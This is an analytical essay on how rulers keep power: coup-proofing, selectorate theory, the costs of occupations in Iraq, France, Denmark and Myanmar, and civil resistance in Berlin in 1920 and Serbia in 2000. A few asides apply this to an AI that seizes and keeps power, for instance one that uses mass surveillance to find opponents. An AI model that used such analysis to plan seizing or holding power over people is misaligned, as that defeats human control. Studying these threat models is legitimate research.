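De Bruin's result is nearly the opposite of what Capozza's theory predicts for a better-defended ruler. Perhaps the growth of a rival force, like the prospect of a purge, drives officers to act despite worse odds, or perhaps they misjudge how hard the new force will fight.

A presidential guard can itself become a danger, as it did in Burkina Faso. Blaise Compaoré, who took power there in a 1987 coup, relied on a well-equipped presidential guard regiment, which remained in place after he fell in 2014. In September 2015 the regiment arrested the transitional president and prime minister and declared its own general, Gilbert Diendéré, head of state. Regular army units marched on the capital, and Diendéré gave up within a week. The transitional government then dissolved the regiment.

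### What loyalty costs

A third remedy is to pay supporters. In Sudduth's data, dictators with larger military budgets were less likely to lose power to a coup. How much a ruler needs to pay depends on what his supporters could get elsewhere. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory, an attempt to work this out, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). A simplified version follows.

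Let R be the revenue the ruler can spend each year, W the number of supporters he needs to stay in power, and S the number of people a ruler could choose them from. Each current supporter receives a payment g every year. A supporter values a payment next year at d times the same payment now, where d is between 0 and 1.

A supporter who stays loyal gets g this year, a payment worth dg next year, d²g the year after, and so on. The total is g/(1 − d). A challenger can try to outbid this by promising to share out a whole year's revenue among those who help him, which gives each of them R/W. But once he is in power, he will choose his permanent supporters afresh. Someone who defects to him has only a W/S chance of being among them and receiving g a year from then on. The supporter therefore stays if

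g/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + d(W/S)g/(1 − d).

Rearranging gives the smallest payment that keeps him loyal:

g = (1 − d)(R/W)/(1 − dW/S).

Suppose R/W = 10 and d = 0.9. If a ruler needs only one in a hundred of the people who could serve him (W/S = 0.01), the payment required for loyalty is about 1.0, which takes about 10% of his revenue. If he needs half of them, the payment is about 1.8, which takes about 18%. If he needs all of them, it is 10, which takes all his revenue.

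A ruler can therefore keep supporters loyal by giving them less when they are easy to replace. A supporter who could lose a privileged place to any of a hundred others will hesitate to help bring in a new ruler, while one who is sure of a place under any ruler has much less to lose.

The rate at which supporters discount future payments matters even more in this example. Suppose they expect whoever rules to fall soon, so d drops to 0.5. Even with W/S = 0.01, the required payment rises from about 1.0 to about 5.0, half of all revenue. A reputation for instability makes loyalty expensive, which may be one reason coups recur.

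For a new junta, the relevant S may be small. A country can have thousands of officers but only a few who command troops near the palace, and if the ruler needs most of those few, he has to pay them well. Promoting unknown officers or creating a new guard gives him more people to choose from, so a rival force may lower the price of loyalty even if it never fights.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the risk that an officer who joins a failed coup will be killed. Fear of death lowers the payment a ruler has to make, but defectors in the model risk only their income. Zhu also considers it nearly impossible to calculate the sizes of W and S in real autocracies, where selection happens in secret. The numbers therefore illustrate the model's logic and are not estimates of any regime's wage bill.

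Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that rulers make the system more autocratic when the main threat to their power comes from insiders, and liberalise when it comes from the public. When a ruler faces both threats at once, the remedy for one can make the other worse.

A coup can also shrink the revenue that pays for loyalty. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper *Political Fragility*, Aya and Tucker (2026) estimate that coup attempts, including failed ones, reduce economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and by about five points in total over the following five years. In the selectorate model, this loss alone does not endanger the ruler, because a challenger would inherit the same poorer state and so have less to offer too. But Aya and Tucker find that in many cases economic sanctions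 cause much of the loss, so a rival who could get the sanctions lifted might be able to promise supporters more than the ruler has.

### Coup leaders who ruled for decades

Some coup leaders did solve these problems. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and kept it for 42 years. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, describes how he did it. Gaddafi began as chairman of a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative posts and seemed to be losing influence. In 1975, some members of the council and several army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He cut the council to five members, then abolished it in 1977. He also began to fill sensitive military posts with members of his tribe and, later, his family.

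Muammar Gaddafi needed help from East German military advisers to crush another coup attempt in 1980. He then armed "revolutionary committees" and built several overlapping security forces, including a brigade under one of his sons. After officers from an allied tribe joined a failed coup in 1993, he entrusted the regime's protection to a single loyal guard unit.

Timoneda and colleagues argue that Gaddafi's career fits a general pattern. A failed coup shows a dictator which of his allies are disloyal, and it discourages the rest from attempting another soon. They studied dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010 and found that large, rapid increases in a dictator's personal power tended to follow failed coups. Failed assassinations and the outbreak of civil wars, which come from outside the regime, did not have this effect. A failed coup thus gives the ruler an opening like the one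 Sudduth finds after a successful coup.

Svolik calls a ruler in Gaddafi's later position an established autocrat, meaning one whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. A dictator becomes one by repeatedly taking a little more power when his allies are too unsure of success to rebel. Svolik expects this to be rare, because any of these attempts could end in a coup, but to happen occasionally in every kind of dictatorship. He compares such a ruler to Machiavelli's Ottoman sultan, whose ministers had no power of their own.

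These careers are good evidence that r can fall a long way during one ruler's lifetime, but weaker evidence that lowering it takes little money or risk. Gaddafi spent decades buying support and maintaining rival forces, and he survived several attempts to overthrow him that might have succeeded. Looking only at rulers who lasted also makes their methods seem more reliable than they were, since others may have used the same methods and fallen early.

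Safety from insiders also doesn't protect a ruler from everyone else. Gaddafi fell to an uprising that became a civil war, and a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein. Compaoré purged his allies as thoroughly as either of them. In 1983 he had helped Thomas Sankara, Jean-Baptiste Lingani and Henri Zongo take power in Burkina Faso. Soldiers killed Sankara in Compaoré's coup four years later, and in 1989 Compaoré had the other two executed. He then ruled for another 25 years. In October 2014, when he tried to change the constitution to run again, crowds stormed and burned the parliament. He resigned the next day, although his presidential guard was still intact.

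## What occupation and insurgency cost

Compaoré, Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein all fell to opponents outside their own regimes. Military occupations and insurgencies (sustained armed resistance to a government or occupier by irregular forces) provide the best evidence on the resources needed to guard against such opponents, and therefore on the counterargument's third premise.

### Why insurgents are cheap to field and expensive to find

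Insurgents choose when and where to attack, while the government has to protect everything they might attack. Suppose a province has 1,000 bridges, police posts and power stations, and a band of 30 rebels could attack any of them. A government that wants to match the band's numbers at every site needs 30,000 guards on duty at once. Patrols and mobile reserves reduce that number, but it still depends mostly on how much the government has to protect and very little on the number of rebels.

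The greater difficulty is a lack of information. Insurgents survive by looking like everybody else. They are few and lightly armed, so an army that knew who they were and where they slept could usually defeat them quickly.

Suppose 500 of a town's 100,000 people are insurgents. The police's method for identifying suspects flags 90% of the insurgents and 5% of everyone else. If they arrest everyone it flags, they get 450 insurgents and 4,975 innocent people, so only about one prisoner in twelve is an insurgent. The other prisoners' families now have a grievance. If better information cuts the share of innocent people flagged to 0.1%, the police arrest the same 450 insurgents but only about 100 innocent people.

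Neighbours are the best source of information about insurgents, because they often know who the fighters are. But a villager who sees soldiers once a month and rebels every night has good reason to keep quiet. The government therefore has to station people permanently in thousands of villages.

Punishing whole villages takes less effort than identifying individual fighters, and terror sometimes produces obedience. It works badly when soldiers punish people regardless of what they do, because staying out of the rebellion then no longer keeps anyone safe. An AI that could read a country's messages and track its phones might identify fighters much more accurately than an army can, at least until the fighters stopped using phones.

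### Twenty per thousand

Military planners have often used a simple rule for the size of force they need: 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The usual source is Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, an article by the same author as the study of coup-proofing. Quinlivan argues that the number of guerrillas has little to do with the number of troops required. Most of the force protects the population and cuts off its support for the insurgents, so its size should depend on the size of the population. He adds up soldiers and police in a range of cases:

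| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 |
| US Constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| UN mission in Cambodia | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab | 5.7 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

The famous ratio of about 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants comes from Malaya and Northern Ireland, but Quinlivan doesn't present it as a rule. He calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive", notes that these forces did not always succeed, and argues that a large enough force is necessary for success but does not guarantee it. Northern Ireland had about this ratio for more than 25 years, and the conflict there ended in a negotiated settlement.

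The foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history of seven earlier operations, calls the assumptions behind the figure of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants questionable. Jeffrey Friedman tested the figure more systematically in a 2011 article in *Security Studies*, using data on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better, but he found no threshold, at 20 or anywhere else, that reliably separated success from failure. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that recent studies generally agree that more troops help, but that the argument over a fixed ratio remains unresolved.

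Troop numbers may matter more than such comparisons suggest. Governments tend to send the most troops where the rebels are strongest, which makes large forces look less effective than they are. Still, because some governments win with few troops and others lose with many, there is no threshold from which to calculate the minimum force needed to hold a country.

A study of force requirements published by the U.S. Army found that a more intense insurgency takes more personnel to reverse, but that fewer are needed when a larger share of them are local. Local police speak the language and can tell a stranger from a neighbour, so they reduce the information problem in a way that extra foreign soldiers cannot.

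### Iraq after the invasion

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad in three weeks. President George W. Bush declared major combat over on 1 May. Before the war, the army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, had told the Senate that an occupation would need "something on the order of several hundred thousand troops" (Edelstein 2004, *Occupational Hazards*). Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called this "wildly off the mark". His superior, Donald Rumsfeld, thought it illogical that holding Iraq could take as many troops as winning the war.

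By the summer of 2003, Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues (2003) warned in *RAND Review* that the United States had not supplied the troop levels historically required to stabilise war-torn countries. Iraq had nearly 25 million people, so a standard of 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants meant 500,000 foreign troops, more than three times the number there, according to Quinlivan's essay as quoted by the weblog OxBlog (2003).

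Even that understates the commitment, because soldiers have to go home. If a fraction f of an army is deployed at any time and each tour lasts T months, a soldier spends

T × (1/f − 1)

months at home between tours. With six-month tours and a fifth of the army deployed, that comes to 24 months. Giving soldiers two years at home would therefore take an army of 2.5 million to keep 500,000 in Iraq. Quinlivan called such numbers "clearly not feasible" and concluded that Iraq needed its own security forces quickly. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, also looked into how long the army could keep up the occupation. In a letter of September 2003, the Congressional Budget Office (2003) named training, family separation and the retention of good soldiers among the limits on a long deployment.

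The United States never came close to having 500,000 troops in Iraq. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Troop Levels in the Afghan and Iraq Wars, FY2001-FY2012*, it averaged 130,600 there in the 2004 fiscal year, or about 5 per 1,000 inhabitants. The average peaked at 157,800 in 2008. These figures leave out allied troops and the many Americans who supported the war from neighbouring countries.

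Comparing 5 with 20 exaggerates the shortage of Americans, however, because Quinlivan's ratios include local forces. Britain's 111,000 personnel in Malaya included about 71,000 police and special constables. The regular troops, some of them Malay, came to about 7 per 1,000, not far above the American figure for Iraq. The most serious shortage in Iraq was of local forces. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs. It lost much of the local force that might have worked for it and gave many trained soldiers a reason to fight it.

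Counting Iraqi and allied forces, the total eventually reached about 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents at the peak of the American surge of 2007 and 2008. Violence fell sharply, but many Sunni tribes had by then turned against the jihadists and were identifying them to the Americans, so we can't tell from this episode whether the larger force or the better information reduced the violence.

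The costs in money and lives show why Rumsfeld's comparison misled him. Garamone's *DOD getting $62.9 billion to help pay for war* reports that on 16 April 2003 the Pentagon's comptroller, Dov Zakheim, put the cost of the war so far at $20 billion. About two months into the occupation he put it at $48 billion, including $30 billion for moving troops to the region and building facilities before the war, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Iraq war cost now 48 billion*. The Congressional Research Service (2009) estimated that spending on Iraq had reached about $683 billion by the end of September 2009, about 14 times Zakheim's $48 billion for the build-up, the invasion and the first weeks of occupation combined.

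The occupation was expensive mainly because it was long, not because it was more intense than the invasion. The invasion lasted six weeks, while the occupation and the war that followed it lasted years. Before the war, the Congressional Budget Office had expected fighting to cost $6–9 billion a month and an occupation $1–4 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported a Pentagon estimate of $3.9 billion a month that August, just inside the range predicted for an occupation. The monthly cost later rose, and was $7.3 billion in July 2009.

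American deaths followed a similar pattern. Conetta (2003), in *The Wages of War*, counts 148 American, 53 allied and between 11,000 and 15,000 Iraqi deaths in the invasion. Figures from the Congressional Research Service (2005) imply that hostile fire killed 113 Americans before 1 May 2003, the announced end of major combat, and 1,026 in the 22 months after it. The monthly rate fell from about 80 to about 47, but nine tenths of these deaths came after that date.

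*Blood and Treasure*, from Brown University's Costs of War project, gives a much larger total of $1.79 trillion up to 2023, or $2.89 trillion with veterans' care until 2050, and counts between 550,000 and 580,000 people killed. These totals cover Syria as well as Iraq, including the later war against Islamic State, so they are too broad to measure the cost of holding Iraq.

Iraq is strong evidence that holding a country can cost far more than seizing it. It is weaker evidence about whether a usurper would give up. American troops left in 2011 because the United States did not need to control Iraq. A general who has seized his own country usually has nowhere comparable to go, and may keep fighting to hold it long after a foreign power would have left.

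### Why most occupations fail

Many other occupations have struggled as Iraq's did. Edelstein examined 24 completed military occupations since 1815 and judged seven to be successes, four mixed and 13 failures. He counts an occupation as a success if it secures enough of the occupier's interests over the long term to justify its cost. This is a demanding test, and Edelstein admits that the judgements are inherently subjective.

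He attributes the failures to time pressure. An occupier needs years to build a government that will not threaten it later, but the longer its troops stay, the more they provoke nationalist resistance and the more people at home want them back. Even a small nationalist minority can make the occupation harder than the occupier will tolerate.

According to Edelstein, an occupier gets more time when the population believes it needs help, both sides fear the same outside threat, and the occupier credibly promises to leave. Japan after 1945 met all three conditions. The war had ruined the country, its leaders feared the Soviet Union, and the Americans were going to hand back power. The occupation began with 450,000 troops and lasted almost seven years. Korea had suffered much less war damage and had just escaped decades of Japanese rule, so most Koreans wanted independence and saw little need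 for another occupier. Of the 13 occupations in which the population needed no help with rebuilding, 11 failed, while five of the seven in which it wanted help succeeded.

But six of Edelstein's seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War. They shared a victor, an enemy and a period of rapid economic recovery, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. The seventh was the allied occupation of France after Napoleon.

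Occupations with modest aims did not succeed more often. Of the 17 that tried to remake a country's politics and economy, nine were at least partly successful, compared with two of the seven that sought only to prevent a security threat. Rebuilding a country may give its people more reason to tolerate the occupier, but occupiers may also attempt it only where they expect it to work.

A usurper who wants to rule permanently cannot credibly promise to leave, and neither could an AI that intended to keep power. Either might still benefit from the other two conditions, especially if the population feared something worse.

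Edelstein's record is an imperfect guide to permanent conquest because he counts only occupiers who meant to leave. This excludes colonies, annexations, Soviet control of Eastern Europe and Germany's wartime rule over France. The Soviet Union kept most of Eastern Europe for more than 40 years, and including that case would make conquest look considerably more durable.

### Conquest that paid for itself

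Peter Liberman studied several of these excluded cases in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) and concluded that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial economy. Such an economy produces far more than its people need to survive, so the conqueror can take more. Its railways, telephones and official records also help the conqueror watch people and move troops. Most of its people depend on wages and food from shops, so they can't easily leave to fight as guerrillas. They may want the conqueror gone, but one person's resistance achieves little and can be fatal.

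France is Liberman's strongest example. After its defeat in June 1940, Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast and left a French government under Marshal Philippe Pétain at Vichy. French ministries, tax offices, courts and railways kept working in both zones. Between one and two thousand German officials supervised the occupied zone's administration. In 1942 the German police there numbered fewer than 3,000. France had around 100,000 police of its own, and they carried out many of the arrests, including mass arrests of Jews for deportation.

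Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, or 400 million francs at an exchange rate Germany had set in its own favour. This was far more than the garrison cost. The daily charge fell to 300 million francs in 1941 and rose to 500 million after German troops entered the southern zone in November 1942. By the liberation in 1944, France had paid more than 600 billion francs. Estimates vary with the method, but in the worst years the burden came to at least about a third of French national income. Germany made an enormous profit from occupying France, unlike the United States in Iraq, which spent billions of dollars a month to run the country.

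Supervising Denmark took even fewer Germans. The Danish government gave in within hours of the invasion on 9 April 1940, and Germany let the king, parliament, courts and police continue. Fewer than a hundred German officials oversaw a country of nearly four million people. Germany drew about eight billion kroner by the end of the war from accounts that the Danish central bank had to fund, roughly a year of Danish national income at pre-war levels. Danish farms also sent Germany large quantities of meat and butter.

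These occupations took few German resources because local people did most of the administration and policing. Germany would have needed about 800,000 of its own men to police France at 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. It avoided this by capturing institutions whose staff went on obeying French or Danish superiors, who complied with German demands. This supports the counterargument's second premise, that real control needs the cooperation or coercion of many people. But it is evidence against the third, because Germany obtained that cooperation for several years with very few of its own resources.

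Germany made some concessions to Denmark and Vichy France. Denmark held a free parliamentary election under occupation as late as March 1943, and Vichy kept a small army and the appearance of sovereignty. Officials in both countries could tell themselves that direct German rule would be worse. In 1940 nearly everyone expected Germany to win the war, so resistance seemed pointless as well as dangerous.

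The arrangement weakened as that expectation faded. In August 1943, after German defeats at Stalingrad and in North Africa, strikes and sabotage spread through Danish towns. Germany demanded the death penalty for saboteurs. The Danish government refused and stopped functioning, though senior civil servants kept the ministries running. A year later the Germans no longer trusted the Danish police, so they disbanded the force and deported about 2,000 of its members. In France, demands for forced labour in Germany drove thousands of young men into hiding, and many of them joined the resistance.

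Even so, Allied armies, rather than either population, drove the Germans out, and guarding against those armies had been by far the greatest military expense of holding France. By June 1944 Germany had nearly 60 divisions in France and the Low Countries, mostly to meet an invasion from the sea. A conqueror with no strong enemies abroad could have done without most of them. Liberman's evidence therefore shows that an obedient administration can keep the expense of internal control very low, but not that it removes the cost of defence against outsiders.

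### Myanmar since the coup of 2021

By contrast, Myanmar's army seized its own country almost without effort and then lost the cooperation of much of the administration.

In November 2020 the party of Aung San Suu Kyi won Myanmar's general election by a landslide. Before dawn on 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained her, the president and other leading politicians. An army-appointed vice-president took over as acting president, declared a state of emergency and transferred power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing. By morning the army had taken control of the capital, state television and the main roads almost without firing a shot.

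Doctors at government hospitals began to strike within two days. Teachers, railway workers, bank staff and civil servants followed, and on 22 February a general strike closed businesses across the country. Banks ran short of cash and trains stopped. According to the World Bank, the economy shrank by about 18% that fiscal year. The strikers hoped to make the country ungovernable by withdrawing their cooperation. Soldiers responded by shooting protesters, killing more than a hundred people on 27 March alone.

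The killings turned a protest movement into a war. In April, ousted members of parliament formed a rival National Unity Government. It announced its own armed force in May and declared a "people's defensive war" in September. Thousands of young people from the cities went to the borderlands, where ethnic armed groups had been fighting the state for decades and already had weapons, training camps and territory that the new insurgents could use.

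Myanmar has about 55 million people, so it would need 1.1 million security personnel under the rule of 20 per 1,000. The analyst Ye Myo Hein estimated in 2023 that its army had about 150,000 personnel, perhaps 70,000 of them fit for combat, though outsiders had long put the total at 300,000 or more. His estimate amounts to less than 3 per 1,000, excluding police. The army compensated with artillery and air strikes, which need few soldiers but do not help identify fighters among civilians. It also burned villages, which gave their inhabitants more reason to join the resistance.

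In October 2023 three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive in north-eastern Myanmar, and other groups attacked elsewhere. They took dozens of towns and hundreds of bases. In August 2024 the army lost its north-eastern regional headquarters at Lashio, the first regional headquarters ever to fall to rebels. It lost a second, in the western state of Rakhine, that December. Around this time, a BBC investigation found that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory, while ethnic armies and resistance groups held 42% and the rest was contested.

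The regime recovered ground through conscription and drones, with little help from popular support, though many observers had expected it to collapse. In February 2024 it announced that it would enforce a dormant conscription law covering men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27. It planned to draft about 5,000 people a month. Many young men avoided the draft by fleeing abroad or joining the rebels, but it still replaced much of what the army had lost. The regime also bought large numbers of drones, which had previously been one of the resistance's few advantages.

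Foreign help mattered at least as much. Russia supplied aircraft and weapons. China had tolerated the 2023 offensive at first, partly because the regime was protecting criminal gangs that defrauded Chinese citizens from the border area. As the army's position worsened, China began to worry about a collapse, so it closed border crossings, cut off supplies and pressured the ethnic armies that depended on trade with it. In April 2025 the group that had captured Lashio handed the city back after Chinese mediation. The army retook several other northern towns that year, and in October another ethnic army agreed to give up two more, again through Chinese mediation.

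The regime then used this recovery to try to make its rule more regular. It had already dissolved Aung San Suu Kyi's party when it held elections in three rounds between December 2025 and January 2026. There was no voting in large areas it did not control, and the army's own party won easily. In April 2026 the new parliament elected Min Aung Hlaing president, and he passed command of the armed forces to a loyal general. The war continued, and the ethnic Arakan Army still held most of Rakhine.

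Min Aung Hlaing has stayed in office for more than five years without ever fully controlling the country. His opponents mainly hold hills, borderlands and villages, while the army has kept Yangon, Mandalay and the capital, Naypyidaw, a purpose-built city far from the old centres of protest. Much of the regime's revenue comes from these cities and from gas exports, and the army uses the cities' airfields to bomb territory it has lost. The resistance is made up of many groups with different aims, so some can make peace while others fight on.

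The officers have also stayed united. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, mostly from the lower ranks, but no senior commander defected with a large formation. Many officers' families live in military compounds, and army-owned companies provide some of their income. After years of atrocities, officers also have reason to fear what would happen to them if the regime fell. A failing war gave officers in Burkina Faso a motive to overthrow two rulers in one year, but in Myanmar it may have tied officers more closely to their rulers.

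The generals seized power in one morning, but holding it has led to enormous losses of life, economic output and territory, much as the counterargument predicts. The insurgency has clearly added to these losses, but it has much less clearly made the generals more likely to be removed. A usurper who values power above everything else, and whose forces keep obeying, can apparently bear such losses for a long time.

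## Pillars of support and the withdrawal of cooperation

Civil resistance is organised unarmed opposition through strikes, boycotts, protest and refusal to obey. Because it relies mainly on refusing to cooperate, its record is the best evidence on whose cooperation a ruler needs. Myanmar's generals survived the strikes of 2021 while their officers kept obeying, so a ruler can evidently do without some people's cooperation for years.

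### Sharp and Helvey on obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory on an idea close to Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power: the belief that the ruler has a right to command, the number of people who help, their skills, habits of mind that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six come from other people. A ruler cannot personally collect taxes, repair power lines and guard prisons. Even punishing disobedience requires police and jailers who obey.

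Sharp thinks people obey from habit, fear, a sense of duty, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference or lack of confidence. All of these can change, so he regards obedience as voluntary in the end, even under threat, because someone who would rather go to prison than comply can refuse.

This is true of a population as a whole, but it doesn't help any one person much. The police can arrest a single clerk who refuses to process tax returns, though they could not arrest every clerk. Each clerk therefore has to guess what the others will do, like the officers in Singh's account of coups. Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, argued in 1989 that Sharp's picture of a ruler facing a mass of subjects also leaves out social structure. The clerk takes orders from a supervisor, owes money to a bank and may despise the people on strike. Sharp's theory explains why mass refusal would bring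 down a ruler, but it doesn't predict when people will refuse.

Robert Helvey, a retired US Army colonel, made the theory more practical in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004). His list of a ruler's pillars of support includes the police, the military, civil servants, the media, business, young people, workers, religious organisations and non-governmental organisations. A movement can use the list to work out which pillars its opponent relies on most and how to win over or neutralise the people in them. The answers differ between countries. For example, a regime that depends on gas exports can manage without schoolteachers for longer than without gas engineers.

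### How a strike can bring down a ruler

A large strike costs the ruler money and shows everyone how many others are refusing. The ruler can make concessions, wait for the strikers to run out of food, or use force. Force requires police and soldiers to attack unarmed people, perhaps including their relatives. Some police and soldiers may delay, report sick or claim they never received the order. If nobody punishes them, their colleagues learn that refusing is safer than they had thought.

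A loyalty shift occurs when members of a pillar stop obeying the ruler or join the opposition. Once enough of the security forces have shifted, nobody carries out the ruler's orders, or the generals tell him to leave before they lose control of their own men. In 2019, Sudan's army deposed the dictator Omar al-Bashir after months of demonstrations and strikes. Such a case can count as both a success for civil resistance and a removal by insiders, so Svolik's finding that insiders removed about two thirds of fallen dictators may understate the role of crowds.

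Repression can also make matters worse for the ruler. Violence against unarmed people can bring more of them into the streets, divide the ruler's supporters and attract foreign condemnation. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, calls this "backfire". They expect it to happen less often when the opposition is armed, because soldiers under fire tend to stick together and risk being killed if they surrender.

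The process can stop at any stage. Strikers may go hungry, or the soldiers may come from a different region or ethnic group and shoot without hesitation.

### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch in Germany is the classic case of usurpers who seized a government but could not run it. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, and the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered a volunteer naval brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to allow it. On the night of 12 March 1920 the brigade marched on the capital. Noske asked his generals to resist, but nearly all were unwilling to let soldiers fire on soldiers. The president and most of the ministers fled, first to Dresden and then to Stuttgart. By early morning the brigade had taken the government quarter without a fight, and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing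 official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

That same day a call for a general strike went out in the names of the Social Democratic ministers, and the trade unions took it up. By Monday 15 March, Berlin had almost no trams, newspapers, gas or electricity. Perhaps 12 million people across Germany stopped work. Senior civil servants in most of the ministries would not take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money without an authorised signature. On 17 March, Berlin's security police demanded that Kapp resign. He resigned that day, after about four and a half days as chancellor, and Lüttwitz soon gave up too.

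Kapp's soldiers could occupy a ministry but not do its work. The ministers whom Berlin's civil servants recognised as their superiors had escaped and were telling them to refuse. French and Danish officials later worked under German occupation because their recognised superiors told them to carry on. If Kapp's brigade had caught the German ministers, or persuaded a few to serve under him, the civil servants might have cooperated.

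It is hard to say how much the strike itself contributed, because Kapp's government was already weak when the strike fully took hold on the Monday. Many officials had refused to cooperate, most generals outside Berlin were waiting to see who would win, and the conservative parties gave Kapp little open support. In Bavaria, army commanders used the same crisis to push out a Social Democratic premier, and the right-wing government that replaced him stayed in office with the support of the local administration and armed citizens' militias.

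The army was much more willing to act once its opponents had guns. Workers in the Ruhr industrial region armed themselves during the strike and kept fighting after Kapp had gone. The restored government sent in troops, including units that had supported the putsch, and they killed more than a thousand people.

### Belgrade, October 2000

In Serbia the decisive pillar was the police. Slobodan Milošević had dominated the country since the late 1980s and had survived large protests in 1991 and in the winter of 1996–97. In spring 2000, Helvey taught Sharp's ideas in Budapest to activists from Otpor, a movement that Belgrade students had founded two years earlier. Otpor treated policemen as possible allies, and according to a 2006 article by Anika Binnendijk and the former Otpor activist Ivan Marovic, it deliberately tried to influence the security forces. Activists who were arrested told the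 policemen that they were all victims of the same system.

Milošević then called a presidential election for 24 September and lost it. The opposition counted more than half the vote for its candidate, Vojislav Koštunica. The official commission put him just below half, which would have required a runoff. The opposition refused to take part and called for strikes. On 29 September miners stopped work at Kolubara, whose coal fuelled about half of Serbia's electricity. Police moved in on 4 October, but thousands of people from nearby towns pushed through their cordon, and the officers did not shoot.

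The next day hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade. Convoys from the provinces drove through police roadblocks, and crowds stormed the federal parliament and the state television building. The police fired tear gas and then mostly gave up, while the army stayed in its barracks. Milošević conceded on 6 October.

On the night of 4 October, before the crowd arrived, the opposition leader Zoran Đinđić met Milorad Ulemek, who commanded the most dangerous unit, a heavily armed special police force. Ulemek promised that his men would not intervene if the demonstrators left them alone. This shift in loyalty came before the storming of parliament, so the storming cannot have caused it. The election, the miners' strike and the prospect of an enormous crowd probably did, since by then Ulemek could guess who was going to win.

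Milošević's opponents later suffered for accepting this help. Ulemek and his unit kept their weapons and influence under the new government. In March 2003 a member of the unit shot and killed Đinđić, who was by then Serbia's prime minister, and a court later convicted Ulemek of organising the murder. Armed men whom a movement wins over from a ruler can later turn on the movement, just as plotters in a junta can turn on each other.

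### The record of 323 campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth compiled 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to find out how often civil resistance works. Nearly all of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. The list excludes movements with narrower aims, such as the American civil rights movement. The nonviolent cases came from the scholarly literature, and experts then suggested missing cases. Most of the violent cases came from databases of wars. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

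By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that nonviolent campaigns were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully when the regime responded with violence. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

Stephan and Chenoweth found weaker evidence on loyalty shifts than they had expected. Security forces defected in 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones, but in a regression, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defections. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large defection by soldiers or police. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants or business leaders may have changed sides instead, as in several of the European revolutions of 1989, but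 their data did not record this.

Roughly half of the serious nonviolent campaigns in the data failed to achieve their goals. These figures don't give the yearly rate at which rulers are removed, because they leave out the years in which no campaign arose.

### What the critics dispute

Nonviolent movements that a government crushes at the start rarely make the news, so the data probably contain too few of them. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged this in 2008 and called it their study's main limitation. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reports that the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 overlooked campaigns in one region, 11 of them nonviolent, and that only three of those 11 succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the first version of the data had missed some cases, but that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for including them. Coup data have the same weakness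 when they leave out plots that never became attempts.

For every 100 nonviolent campaigns in the data, about 104 failed ones would have to be missing to lower the success rate from 53% to 26% and close the whole gap. Small violent uprisings are missing as well, because the main source for violent cases includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

Dworschak tested the narrower claim that nonviolence still helps after controlling for other differences between campaigns. He reran the eight main regressions in Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the book that grew out of the article. In three of them, the effect of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The book had marked it with the stars that usually denote significance, but those stars came from a joint test of nonviolence and the number of participants. In the fullest model that did give a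 significant result, adding one failed nonviolent campaign to the data usually made that result insignificant.

The model covers 134 campaigns, in which 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded (58%) and 23 of 84 violent ones (27%). One more nonviolent failure would lower 58% only to 57%. The result is sensitive to such a small change because it was only just significant to begin with. If nonviolence made no difference, chance would produce an effect at least this large about 7% of the time. The model also controls for the number of participants, which removes much of the effect if nonviolence works mainly by attracting more people. Without this control, the result survives more missing failures, but Dworschak finds that some unmeasured difference between the campaigns could still explain it. He concludes that the statistics do not establish whether nonviolence works better, and that the two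 methods may be equally effective.

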